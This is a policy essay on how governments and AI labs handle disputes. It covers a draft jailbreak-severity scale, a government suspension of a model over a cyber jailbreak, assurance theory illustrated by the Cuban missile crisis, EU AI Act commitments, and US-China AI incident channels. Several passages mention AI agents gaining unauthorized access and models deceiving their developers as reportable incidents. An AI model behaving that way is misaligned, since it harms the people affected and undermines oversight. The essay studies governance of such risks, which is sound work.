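In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which adds up the scores and converts them to a level from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

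The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Today the same output would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's own comparisons, Amazon's finding would probably score zero as well. Readers have reason to be cautious when a company proposes a scale that gives little weight to the jailbreak that shut down its own product, but that doesn't make the scale wrong. While the model was still offline, CNAS independently recommended asking whether a jailbreak unlocks anything that people can't already get elsewhere. CNAS would also consider whether the jailbreak works only for a single question or throughout a long task that the model carries out on its own.

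Measuring jailbreaks against existing tools means that each careless release lowers the standard for everyone else. If another lab released a model as good at hacking as Mythos but with weak safeguards, a jailbreak that fully unlocked Fable 5 would fall from critical to zero, although the attacks it made possible would be just as harmful. The lower rating makes sense for a company deciding which flaw to fix first, since attackers would simply use the other model, but it is a problem for a government trying to limit hacking overall.

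The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since published its own framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft. The Forum's framework scores nearly the same four qualities from zero to three, and capability gain again limits the final rating. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then. Labs and governments therefore still have no agreed scale in use more than five months after the settlement.

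Agreeing on a scale also won't settle who applies it. Gleave, whose nonprofit FAR.AI tests models for many of the leading labs, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that labs listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe their findings are. The labs also set their own timetables for fixing problems and don't guarantee that they will act. The Commerce Department could force Anthropic to respond by taking its models offline, but outside researchers can't.

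### Why the Pentagon dispute did not end this way

Four months earlier, Anthropic had faced another ultimatum from the same administration, over the military use of Claude:

| | Pentagon | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Who decides how the military may use Claude? | How dangerous is this jailbreak? |
| Could tests help? | Only with the reliability of autonomous weapons | Yes |
| Time to comply | Three days | 90 minutes, according to unnamed sources |
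| Anthropic's response | Refused, then sued | Complied under protest, then negotiated |
| Outcome | Still in court nine months later | Controls lifted after 18 days |

The shorter deadline led to the quicker settlement, so the extra time can't explain the difference. A better explanation is that the Fable 5 dispute was largely about facts, and engineers from both sides could run the same prompts and see the results. Amodei and Hegseth disagreed about whether a supplier should be able to restrict an army, which no test could have settled.

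The two departments also wanted very different concessions. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up limits that its staff and supporters cared about, while the Commerce Department wanted stronger safeguards. Few staff or supporters would object to a stricter classifier, so Amodei could give way in June without losing the support that had made it so hard for him to give way in February.

Pressure also shaped the settlement. Anthropic's comparisons supported what it had said on the first night, yet it still added the classifier and made the commitments. The company had filed to go public, and Herrera and Nolan described the controls as an existential threat to it. The government also had reasons to settle. In an open letter that Steptoe quotes, a group led by the security expert Alex Stamos complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Charlie Bullock of the research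 group LawAI thought Lutnick's letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers never designed for AI services open to the public.

The Fable 5 dispute also raised the general question of who may take a model off the market and by what procedure. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a law that makes the process transparent and fair. Leaving that question open made the settlement easier to reach, but it also means the next suspension could begin the same way.

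### The precedent

Critics objected to the procedure more than to the outcome. The Atlantic Council complained that the government can now suspend an AI company's main product with little warning, using criteria the public has never seen. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the administration's approach. Representative Sam Liccardo wrote to Lutnick on June 18 that the order seemed to be a significant new use of export control law (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). In August, a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) noted that the department and Anthropic had negotiated out of public view.

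The effects may already have spread to another lab. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that on June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI did so without an export order, but it had just seen how one affected Anthropic.

The administration replies that it acted as a last resort and against an unusual model. An official told Axios that other models on the market didn't pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government before release. A more general argument for acting first is that Commerce could restore a suspended model within weeks, as it did, whereas nobody can undo a cyberattack. That argument is strongest when officials have little time and good evidence of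 danger, but on the public evidence the danger here was small.

The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before the government suspends a widely used model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The Fable 5 suspension lasted only 18 days, so the expiry date would not have shortened it. It might still have improved Anthropic's position in the talks, because the company could have waited for the order to lapse. The standard of evidence would have mattered more, because Lutnick's letter described a risk of future misuse. Unless the government had proof that someone was already exploiting the jailbreak, he probably could not have issued the order. A rule that strict would also prevent officials from acting on a truly dangerous jailbreak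 until it had done widespread damage.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage labs from being open with the government about their models. Outside testers could also stop reporting flaws, because a company that mentions one to an official now knows the product may become unavailable the next day. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking about their company having "snitched".

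## Assurances and face-saving offers

A lab has little reason to obey a regulator if it expects to be punished anyway. Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* that "one more step and I shoot" stops people only if they also believe "and if you stop, I won't". The second statement is an assurance. As the Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* explains, the party giving an assurance still means its threat, and promises only that a target that complies won't be harmed.

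### When compliance pays

Suppose a regulator threatens a lab with a penalty of 10, and the lab would lose 4 by complying. The lab puts the chance of punishment at 80 percent if it defies the regulator and 50 percent if it complies. It expects to lose 8 by defying and 9 by complying (4 plus an average of 5 in punishment), so it defies. If the regulator can convince the lab that the chance of punishment after complying is only 20 percent, the expected loss from complying falls to 6 and the lab complies, although the threat hasn't changed.

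In general, a target complies only if

C < P × (d − a)

where C is the cost of complying, P is the penalty, d is the chance of punishment for defiance and a is the chance of being punished anyway. With a penalty of 10 and a cost of 4, d has to exceed a by more than 40 percentage points.

A heavier penalty can make up for a weak assurance. With d at 80 percent and a at 50, a penalty of 20 would have been enough. But the steps that strengthen a threat often weaken the assurance. Suppose officials denounce the lab on television. This raises d from 80 to 95 percent, but it also raises a from 20 to 60 because the lab now thinks the officials want to hurt it. The difference between them falls from 60 points to 35, and a lab that would have complied refuses.

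The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this the "assurance dilemma" in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025). Coercion by strong states works only about a third of the time, according to Brown University's summary of the book, and Pauly thinks it often fails because targets expect to suffer whatever they do. The low success rate doesn't prove this by itself, since the easy cases may never reach a threat.

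Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that an assurance's credibility depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. A government that can blacklist a company with little harm to itself can still do so after the company has given in, so the company has to rely on how that government has treated others. The US government did not help its reputation when it argued in court that Anthropic might sabotage a future model whatever its contract allowed. A new regulator has no record to judge by. An official can also promise only what their own agency will do, and a lab in the United States may have to worry about several federal agencies and fifty states.

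### How the Cuban missile crisis ended

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the US Navy began stopping ships bound for the island. In a letter to Kennedy on October 24, Khrushchev called this an ultimatum and said that Kennedy would have been "indignant" to receive one himself.

Khrushchev's letter of October 26 was private and much milder. He wrote that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba and recalled its fleet, "this would immediately change everything". Soviet ships would carry no more arms to the island, and the Soviet military specialists would have no reason to stay, but he did not explicitly offer to remove the missiles.

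A day later, in a public letter dated October 27, Khrushchev asked for more. He offered to remove the weapons from Cuba if the United States removed its missiles from Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union would also promise not to invade Turkey, the United States would promise not to invade Cuba, and UN inspectors would check the withdrawals.

That evening Kennedy replied to Khrushchev's letter of October 26 and released his reply to the press. He introduced his terms with the words "As I read your letter," but they were firmer than what Khrushchev had offered. The Soviet Union would remove its weapons from Cuba under UN supervision, and the United States would lift the blockade and give assurances against an invasion. Kennedy did not mention Turkey. He said he was willing to discuss European arms later, but warned that tying Cuba to such questions would make the crisis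 worse.

President Kennedy handled the question of the American missiles in Turkey privately, through his brother Robert, the attorney general, who met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone that night. According to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962), Robert Kennedy said that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty in removing the missiles, but that it would take four or five months and the president could say nothing about it publicly. He explained that NATO had formally approved the missiles, and that announcing a unilateral decision to remove them would tear the alliance apart. He wanted an answer the next day, but called this "a request, and not an ultimatum". Dobrynin replied that his government would not accept ultimatums and that it was good the Americans realized it.

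Both men took care not to call the request an ultimatum, but it was close to one by George and Simons' definition, because it came with a warning that the United States would bomb the missile bases if it had to.

In his public letter of October 28, Khrushchev announced that he had ordered the missiles dismantled and shipped home. He presented this as the natural result of success, saying that he had armed Cuba to prevent an invasion and that Kennedy's promise that there would be none had removed the reason for sending the weapons. He did not mention Turkey. In a secret letter the same day, he explained that he had left it out in deference to Kennedy's position, but that his public terms took Kennedy's concession on Turkey into account.

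Robert Kennedy gave the secret letter back. Dobrynin reported in his telegram of October 30, 1962, that Kennedy said such a document could do "irreparable harm" to his career if it ever surfaced. Kennedy confirmed the understanding aloud and could offer only his word as a guarantee, though he pointed out that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw some American soldiers from Thailand. The Americans kept this promise too. In April 1963 the US Air Force dismantled its missiles in Turkey and Italy without knowing about the deal, according to the National Security Archive (2023).

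The pledge not to invade was almost as informal. A later American memo, published by the State Department, described it as implicit and "never formally buttoned down". Both sides had kept to it anyway, helped by being able to see whether the other was complying. An invasion would be obvious, and American aircraft could look for missiles.

### Why the terms were easier to accept

Kennedy answered the milder letter, which let Khrushchev accept terms he had more or less proposed himself. If Kennedy had answered only the public demand, he would have had to accept or reject the Turkish trade in front of his allies. A lab that gets a conciliatory email from a regulator's lawyers and a harsh press release from the regulator's chief could likewise reply to the lawyers with a precise version of what they seemed to offer. This will fail if the press release reflects the regulator's real position. Kennedy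 reduced that risk by secretly agreeing to the Turkish trade as well.

The earlier bargaining example shows how the secret term helped. A had announced that it would take no less than 0.6 of what was at stake. B would lose 0.2 in standing by giving way in public, so it would concede no more than 0.55, and no deal was possible. Suppose A publicly takes 0.6 but privately hands back 0.1. A ends up with 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it expects from conflict, and keeps its public position. B concedes only 0.5, which it can accept even with the loss of standing.

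A can instead reduce B's loss of standing by letting B describe its own retreat. If B can present the concession as something it wanted anyway, and so loses only 0.05 in standing, it will concede up to 0.7. A can then get its 0.6 without giving anything in return. For this to work, B's supporters have to believe B's version, and A has to resist the temptation to contradict it. Several of Kennedy's advisers later wrote in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that it is wrong to leave a rival superpower "with no way out but war or humiliation".

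### What the secrecy cost

The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) recounts that Kennedy misled three former presidents within hours about the deal that ended the crisis. He then secretly edited a magazine article about the crisis, which began circulating in early December. It opened by saying that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and "the other fellow just blinked". It also accused Adlai Stevenson, the UN ambassador, of wanting a "Munich" because he had proposed the kind of base trade that Kennedy had made.

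Kennedy's aides kept the secret for years after his death. His speechwriter Theodore Sorensen edited Robert Kennedy's diary for publication in 1969 and cut the passages that showed Turkey was part of the deal. He admitted this twenty years later. His admission is good evidence that Dobrynin's cables were accurate because it came from the American side. In their essay in Time, the advisers disclosed the private assurance but still denied that it had been a "deal".

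American officials therefore drew lessons from a crisis that hadn't happened quite as they thought. Lyndon Johnson, who was then vice president and had favored giving up the missiles in Turkey, apparently never learned of the trade. The Washington Monthly suggests that he may have gone into Vietnam believing he had been too soft in 1962. A United States Institute of Peace report recounts that the historian Eliot Cohen blamed some of the later mistakes in Vietnam on hubris after the crisis. Both arguments are hard to test, and Johnson's fear of drawing China and the Soviet Union into the war doesn't look much like hubris.

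Allies were harder to deceive about the deal. *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Nuti) reports that almost everyone in Italy's leadership was said to suspect a deal with Moscow, and that Turkey's defense minister warned that removing the missiles would hurt confidence in the United States.

Khrushchev may have suffered the most, because he had won a concession that he couldn't mention. His colleagues removed him in October 1964. In *The Polyansky Report on Khrushchev's Mistakes in Foreign Policy*, prepared for the occasion, Polyansky (1964) complained that the Soviet Union had accepted "all the demands and conditions dictated by the US", damaged its prestige and left Castro feeling abandoned, while Khrushchev portrayed his defeat as a victory. Polyansky's passage on the crisis mentions neither Turkey nor the pledge not to invade. He was arguing for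 Khrushchev's removal, and Khrushchev's colleagues had many other complaints, so Cuba may not have been the decisive one. But his face-saving account clearly hadn't convinced the people who could dismiss him.

Secrecy protected Kennedy and also kept other governments from learning from the episode that installing missiles in secret might win concessions. Kennedy's advisers wrote in Time that a secret assurance is justified only if the government can keep its word and "no other course can avoid grave damage". Few AI disputes would meet that test. A regulator's secret promise to a lab would also be much harder to defend than a president's promise to a rival superpower, because the public relies on the regulator to treat all labs alike.

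### Retreat, provocation and honor

A survey experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz found that voters judge a leader less harshly for backing down if the leader cites new information as the reason. The source of the pressure also seems to matter. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese citizens about an imagined retreat in a territorial dispute. Respondents accepted the retreat more readily when leaders appealed to China's peaceful character or to United Nations mediation, and less readily when it followed an American military threat.

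*Coercion and Provocation* (2021), by Allan Dafoe, Sophia Hatz and Baobao Zhang, offers the possible explanation that people who feel attacked see their reputation or honor as part of what is at stake. In their survey experiments, hostile acts could make Americans more determined instead of frightening them into giving way. In the compliance condition, such an act raises C, the cost of complying. If a threat adds 3 to C because complying now looks like submission, a lab that would have given way at a cost of 4 faces a cost of 7, and a 60-point difference with a penalty of 10 is no longer enough to make it comply.

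This evidence comes from surveys of citizens about imaginary crises. Khrushchev's indignation on October 24 is a real case, but it didn't stop him from withdrawing the missiles four days later. He may also have exaggerated it for effect, since a leader who seems easy to provoke is more dangerous to threaten. I think the evidence is a good reason to avoid gratuitous insults, which gain the threatener nothing, but not a reason to avoid threats.

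Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Makito Takei, who concluded that an assurance can be made more credible by the reputation a government would lose if it broke it. This is a reason to give the assurance in public, even when the threat is private.

### Exits for companies

Companies can settle a case without admitting wrongdoing, an option Khrushchev lacked. The admission often matters more to them than the fine, because other people can use it to sue. Suppose a lab has a 60 percent chance of losing at trial. If it loses, it pays a fine of 5 and another 5 to private plaintiffs who rely on the judgment, and the trial itself costs 1. The lab expects to lose 7 by fighting, so it will gladly settle for 3 without an admission. If the settlement includes an admission that exposes it to the same private claims, the total rises to 8 and the lab goes to trial. For OpenAI, which eight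 states sued in October, an admission to one state could be expensive in the other seven cases.

When a company settles without admitting wrongdoing, the public may never learn what happened. In 2011 Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve a $285 million settlement between Citigroup and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because the bank had admitted nothing and he had no established facts for judging whether the deal was fair. An appeals court overturned his decision in 2014, reasoning that settlements are a pragmatic way to resolve a case without determining who would have won. That is reasonable for a dispute about money, but in a dispute about safety, other labs may need to know what went wrong. A regulator could ask the lab to publish its test results and the changes it has made, without requiring it to admit that it broke the law.

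A company can also withdraw a product before anyone orders it to. It can then give its own explanation and avoid setting a precedent for the regulator's power, while the regulator gets the product off the market without a court case. But after a voluntary withdrawal, the company can bring the product back whenever it likes, so the regulator may want an enforceable promise that it won't.

In 2024 the EU settled a dispute with TikTok without deciding whether the company had broken the law. That April the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, into TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. It also threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August the Commission accepted TikTok's commitment to keep the rewards program out of the EU permanently, made it legally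 binding, and closed the case. TikTok paid no fine, but breaching the commitment would itself be illegal.

### Commitments under the EU's AI Act

Binding commitments under Article 93 of the AI Act give the Commission a similar tool for general-purpose AI models. A company offers them in a structured dialogue, which the European Commission says in its summary of *Article 91* may take place even before a request for information. An implementing regulation in force since August 10, 2026 adds rules for model evaluations under Article 92 and for fines, covering outside experts, access to the file and a company's right to comment on preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

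According to the text published by the AI Act Service Desk, only providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, can offer binding commitments, and the commitments must reduce such a risk. A company that has only failed to document its training data can't use this option, although it can end the dispute by producing the documents. The Commission doesn't have to accept an offer. If it does, it can declare that there are "no further grounds for action", which is a legal assurance. This lowers a, the chance of punishment after complying, but only for punishment by the Commission, since private plaintiffs and other governments make their own decisions.

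Offering commitments can help a company even if it is later fined, because the European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to consider them when setting the amount.

The first enforcement step, in August, used Article 91. Until then the AI Office had been "very cooperative", according to Mätzler, who represents AI companies before it. Mondaq reports that one set of letters went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the office's informal talks on compliance. Joining the talks therefore seems to have been enough to avoid a letter. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received a separate set of questions about safety, so they can correct any problems without being publicly identified.

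### Whether easy exits reward bad conduct

If a lab can always escape punishment by promising to behave, it may as well misbehave until someone notices. Suppose a lab gains 3 from a careless release and has a 50 percent chance of getting caught. If getting caught always brings a penalty of 10, the average loss is 5, which exceeds the gain and deters the lab. If the lab can instead settle by fixing the problem, and loses only 1 by doing so, the average loss is 0.5 and the lab comes out ahead by releasing carelessly.

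The regulator can avoid this by making the settlement expensive enough. A settlement that costs the lab more than 6 still deters the release, since half of that cost exceeds the gain of 3. A lab that has been caught is still better off with any settlement below 10 than with the full penalty. At 8, for instance, the lab has no reason to misbehave, but has good reason to settle if it does so anyway. Face-saving terms are compatible with this as long as they spare the company embarrassment and not money. They weaken deterrence if embarrassment was much of what deterred the lab, as may be the case for one that recruits on its reputation for safety.

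Each time a company uses a face-saving offer, the next one should also be more limited. A binding commitment helps because the regulator only has to show that the company broke it, which is usually easier than proving the original violation. A company that has already broken one commitment shouldn't be offered another on the same terms.

None of this works if the full penalty is an empty threat, because no lab will pay 8 to escape a fine it doesn't expect. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office promised a "constructive dialogue" with companies, while researchers and campaigners urged it to use its powers early. They argued that the regime's credibility depends on penalties "being used in appropriate circumstances". They have a point, particularly since President Trump had just threatened the EU over an €890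 million fine on Google. If the Commission accepts lenient commitments, labs could suspect that it is afraid of Washington.

### Promising not to use overwhelming power

An assurance is hard to make credible when the speaker will later be strong enough to ignore it. Patell and Guest consider a future in which American AI is so far ahead that the United States could threaten its rivals' survival, which they call "trampling". They aren't sure such an advantage is possible, but a rival that expected it might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. They ask how the United States could show that it would hold back.

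Two problems make assurance harder than ordinary signaling. The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may be trivial once AI has made the country vastly richer and stronger. The type-shift problem is that intentions change. A president who sincerely promises restraint will leave office, and even the same president may want different things once domination becomes possible.

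The paper's appendix models this as a set of games. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, then B decides whether to attack before A gains its advantage. If B waits, A decides whether to use the advantage against B. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a preventive war. If A dominated B, B would lose 100, while A would gain 50 if aggressive and nothing if restrained.

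A sunk cost can't reassure B in this game. A restrained A would accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid the war, but an aggressive A would accept up to 60 because it would also get to dominate B. An insincere state will therefore accept any cost that a sincere one will. This reverses the usual logic of threats, where the sincere sender has more to gain. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

Tying hands can work if A would lose at least 50 by breaking its promise. Both kinds of A then make the promise and keep it. B learns nothing about A's intentions but no longer needs to, because even an aggressive A would lose by attacking. Reducible costs work the same way, for instance if A hands over assets that it gets back only by keeping its promise. A signal can reveal A's type only in the odd case where an aggressive A is so afraid of losing its lead that it would prefer an early war to holding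 back.

In the model of type shift, a restrained A may turn aggressive later, with probability p. B then waits only if p is at most the cost of war divided by the cost of being dominated, which is 10 percent with these numbers. But changing intentions upset the promise only if the penalty is too small for A's later ambitions, which is where the power-shift problem becomes relevant. Otherwise, a penalty of 50 that would restrain an aggressive A today would also restrain an A that became aggressive tomorrow.

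It is hard to see where a penalty of that size would come from. The authors doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it, and a dominant United States might not care what other governments thought. They therefore look for measures that would change what it could do, or what it would lose:

| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
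|---|---|---|
| Write respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow | Models would tend to refuse to help with an attack | Training doesn't make refusals reliable, and the owner can undo it |
| Give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action | A president who ignored Congress would pay more for it | An AI-enabled strike might be too short, or involve too few troops, to count under the law |
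| Keep AI chips in another country and use them remotely | The host could seize or destroy them after an attack | The chips may be worth less than domination, or the US could take them back |
| Build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack | They couldn't start a war | Either side might fool the sensors, and other weapons would remain |
| Disable key American assets automatically after a first strike | An attack would bring its own punishment | A false alarm could be disastrous, and new systems might lack the trigger |

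The last idea has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party reported a serious violation, UN sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

Patell and Guest expect that none of the nearer-term measures would be enough alone. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept the most drastic ones today, and that it is far from obvious that it should. They also warn that some measures could backfire, because new rules for AI weapons might convince a rival that such weapons are close. Verification would be difficult too, because the United States would have to show both that its known models were safe and that it had no secret ones.

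Even the mildest technical measure looks difficult after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which peaked the day after the paper's date. The government would object less to a limit it chose for itself, but officials who would not accept "no mass surveillance" from a contractor may not want a model that can refuse an order on grounds of sovereignty.

The authors are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure what will happen, which they consider the realistic case. The example above supports this view. Suppose B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and a 30 percent chance that it would then use it. The combined risk is 9 percent, just under the 10 percent at which B would attack, so B waits even without assurances. If B puts both chances at 50 percent, the risk is 25 percent. American assurances would then have to cut the second chance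 to below 20 percent, which is much easier than removing all doubt.

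## Hotlines, incident reports and mediators

Kennedy and Khrushchev nearly ran out of time in 1962 partly because their letters were slow to arrive. Khrushchev's conciliatory letter of October 26 took about 12 hours to get from the American embassy in Moscow to the White House, because staff had to translate, encode and transmit it in pieces. His harsher letter followed before Kennedy had answered. Dobrynin later recalled that the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent cables through Western Union, whose messenger came by bicycle. On October 28 Moscow broadcast Khrushchev's acceptance by radio to save time.

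In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line, which opened that August. It was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone usually shown in films. Written messages gave each side time to translate carefully and think before replying.

### What a line adds to cheap talk

A hotline message is still cheap talk, so it can't prove that the sender is resolute. But it arrives quickly, and coding equipment at both ends shows that it came from the other government. This proof of origin matters more now that anyone can use AI to imitate a leader's voice. The line is also private, so a leader can make an offer or drop a demand without an audience.

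A hotline can also help a government explain a move that looks hostile. On June 8, 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft toward the ship and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going only to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Johnson could have been lying, but Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow could soon compare his message with what the aircraft did.

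Accidents involving AI may be harder to explain. Other governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation, according to a paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center in Beijing. Suppose an AI agent from one country breaks into a computer system in another, and the victim thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If the first country denies hostile intent only after the victim complains, the denial gives the victim no reason to change its estimate, because an attacker would say the same.

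A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed is much better evidence of an accident, because an attacker who sends one gives up surprise. If governments give early warning of 60 percent of accidents and only 5 percent of attacks, a warning raises the chance that the intrusion was an accident from 50 percent to 92 percent. But the absence of a warning then lowers that chance to 30 percent. A channel therefore helps a government that hears about its own country's accidents quickly, and may hurt one that doesn't.

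### Lines that nobody answers

On February 4, 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China declined, and its defense ministry later said the United States had used force and so failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Hotlines had failed before. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that a hotline to Beijing had rung in an empty room for hours the few times Washington tried it. China suspended a hotline in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they have rarely used it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

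Some Chinese strategists argue that crisis lines encourage risk-taking, as seat belts can encourage a reckless driver. If a collision near China's coast becomes less dangerous, the United States may send more ships and aircraft there. The same could be true of AI, since a government that expects to explain away an accident has less reason to prevent one. I find this argument more persuasive for naval patrols, which a government chooses to send, than for rogue AI agents, which it would rather not have.

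A more basic problem is that refusing a call is an easy way to show anger, so calls are most likely to go unanswered when tensions are high. Routine contact may help. Operators on the Washington–Moscow line send each other a test message every hour, so somebody is always at the machine. A leader can still ignore a message, but can't plausibly claim that nobody received it.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

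On September 25, 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and an agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel". The American text calls AI "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. Neither passage defines an incident.

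An earlier attempt had gone badly. When the two governments met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing suspects "a trap" in any American proposal to limit a capability. The delegations were also mismatched, since the Americans sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

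Two trade negotiators, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, lead the new dialogue and had already held a first session that week, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Before the summit, Politico's sources described the incident channel as little more than a direct line between the two men. One said it was "not a formal body of experts" (translated from UDN's *川習會前美拋AI通報機制*). In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

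A line between two senior officials who know each other and can reach their presidents has some value. But neither can judge from a computer log whether an AI agent was acting on its own, and both will eventually leave office. The link to trade is also a risk, because a quarrel over tariffs or chips could close the channel, as Pelosi's visit closed the hotline.

It is also unclear what the two men should call each other about. In September Bessent said the United States had proposed notifications of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how they would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. He has since said the two sides could agree on protocols for uncontrollable agents and for cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US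 AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested more specific triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

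Triolo's trigger would produce earlier warnings, and officials could apply it without arguing about how much harm is serious, but it might produce so many warnings that people stop reading them. Chan's would produce few, but by the time a hospital had shut down, the victim would already be looking for someone to blame. The two governments could use both triggers, with technical staff exchanging routine reports and senior officials handling the serious ones.

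It is not publicly clear whether the dialogue session promised for November took place. Bessent said on November 10 that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on November 19. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the meeting included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the two governments may give different accounts of what was agreed.

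At a conference in Qatar on December 5, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for crisis hotlines with China. "We need not agree on everything," she said, but governments could agree on hotlines, incident reporting, testing and evaluation. Pearl (2026), in *U.K. Spy Chief Calls For AI ‘Crisis Hotlines’ With China*, pointed out that Trump and Xi had already agreed to something similar. He added that technical talks on their channel had been due in November and that it was unclear whether anything of substance had come out of Shenzhen.

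The two militaries' new working group on crisis communication first met in Washington on November 2 and 3 and discussed ways to exchange information promptly, UA.News reports. China's foreign ministry had said in September that the two sides would complete a memorandum on the subject. This military channel would be the natural one for an AI failure in a weapon, but a runaway agent from a civilian lab would probably fall to Bessent.

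### What labs must report, and how fast

Bessent can warn He only about incidents that he knows of. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home. The United States has no general federal rule of that kind, but two states have passed laws, and the EU has its own:

| Rule | What a lab must report | Deadline for the first report |
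|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Broadly the same events | 72 hours |
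| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The AI Act requires companies only to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from the code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily. Most leading American labs have signed its safety chapter, but Meta has not.

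A California report can be very short. The lab must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in plain words and say whether it arose from the lab's internal use of a model. The report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may choose to pass it to the federal government. The public will get only an anonymized annual summary. Under the European code, a lab also has to describe the chain of events, the harm and its own response. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

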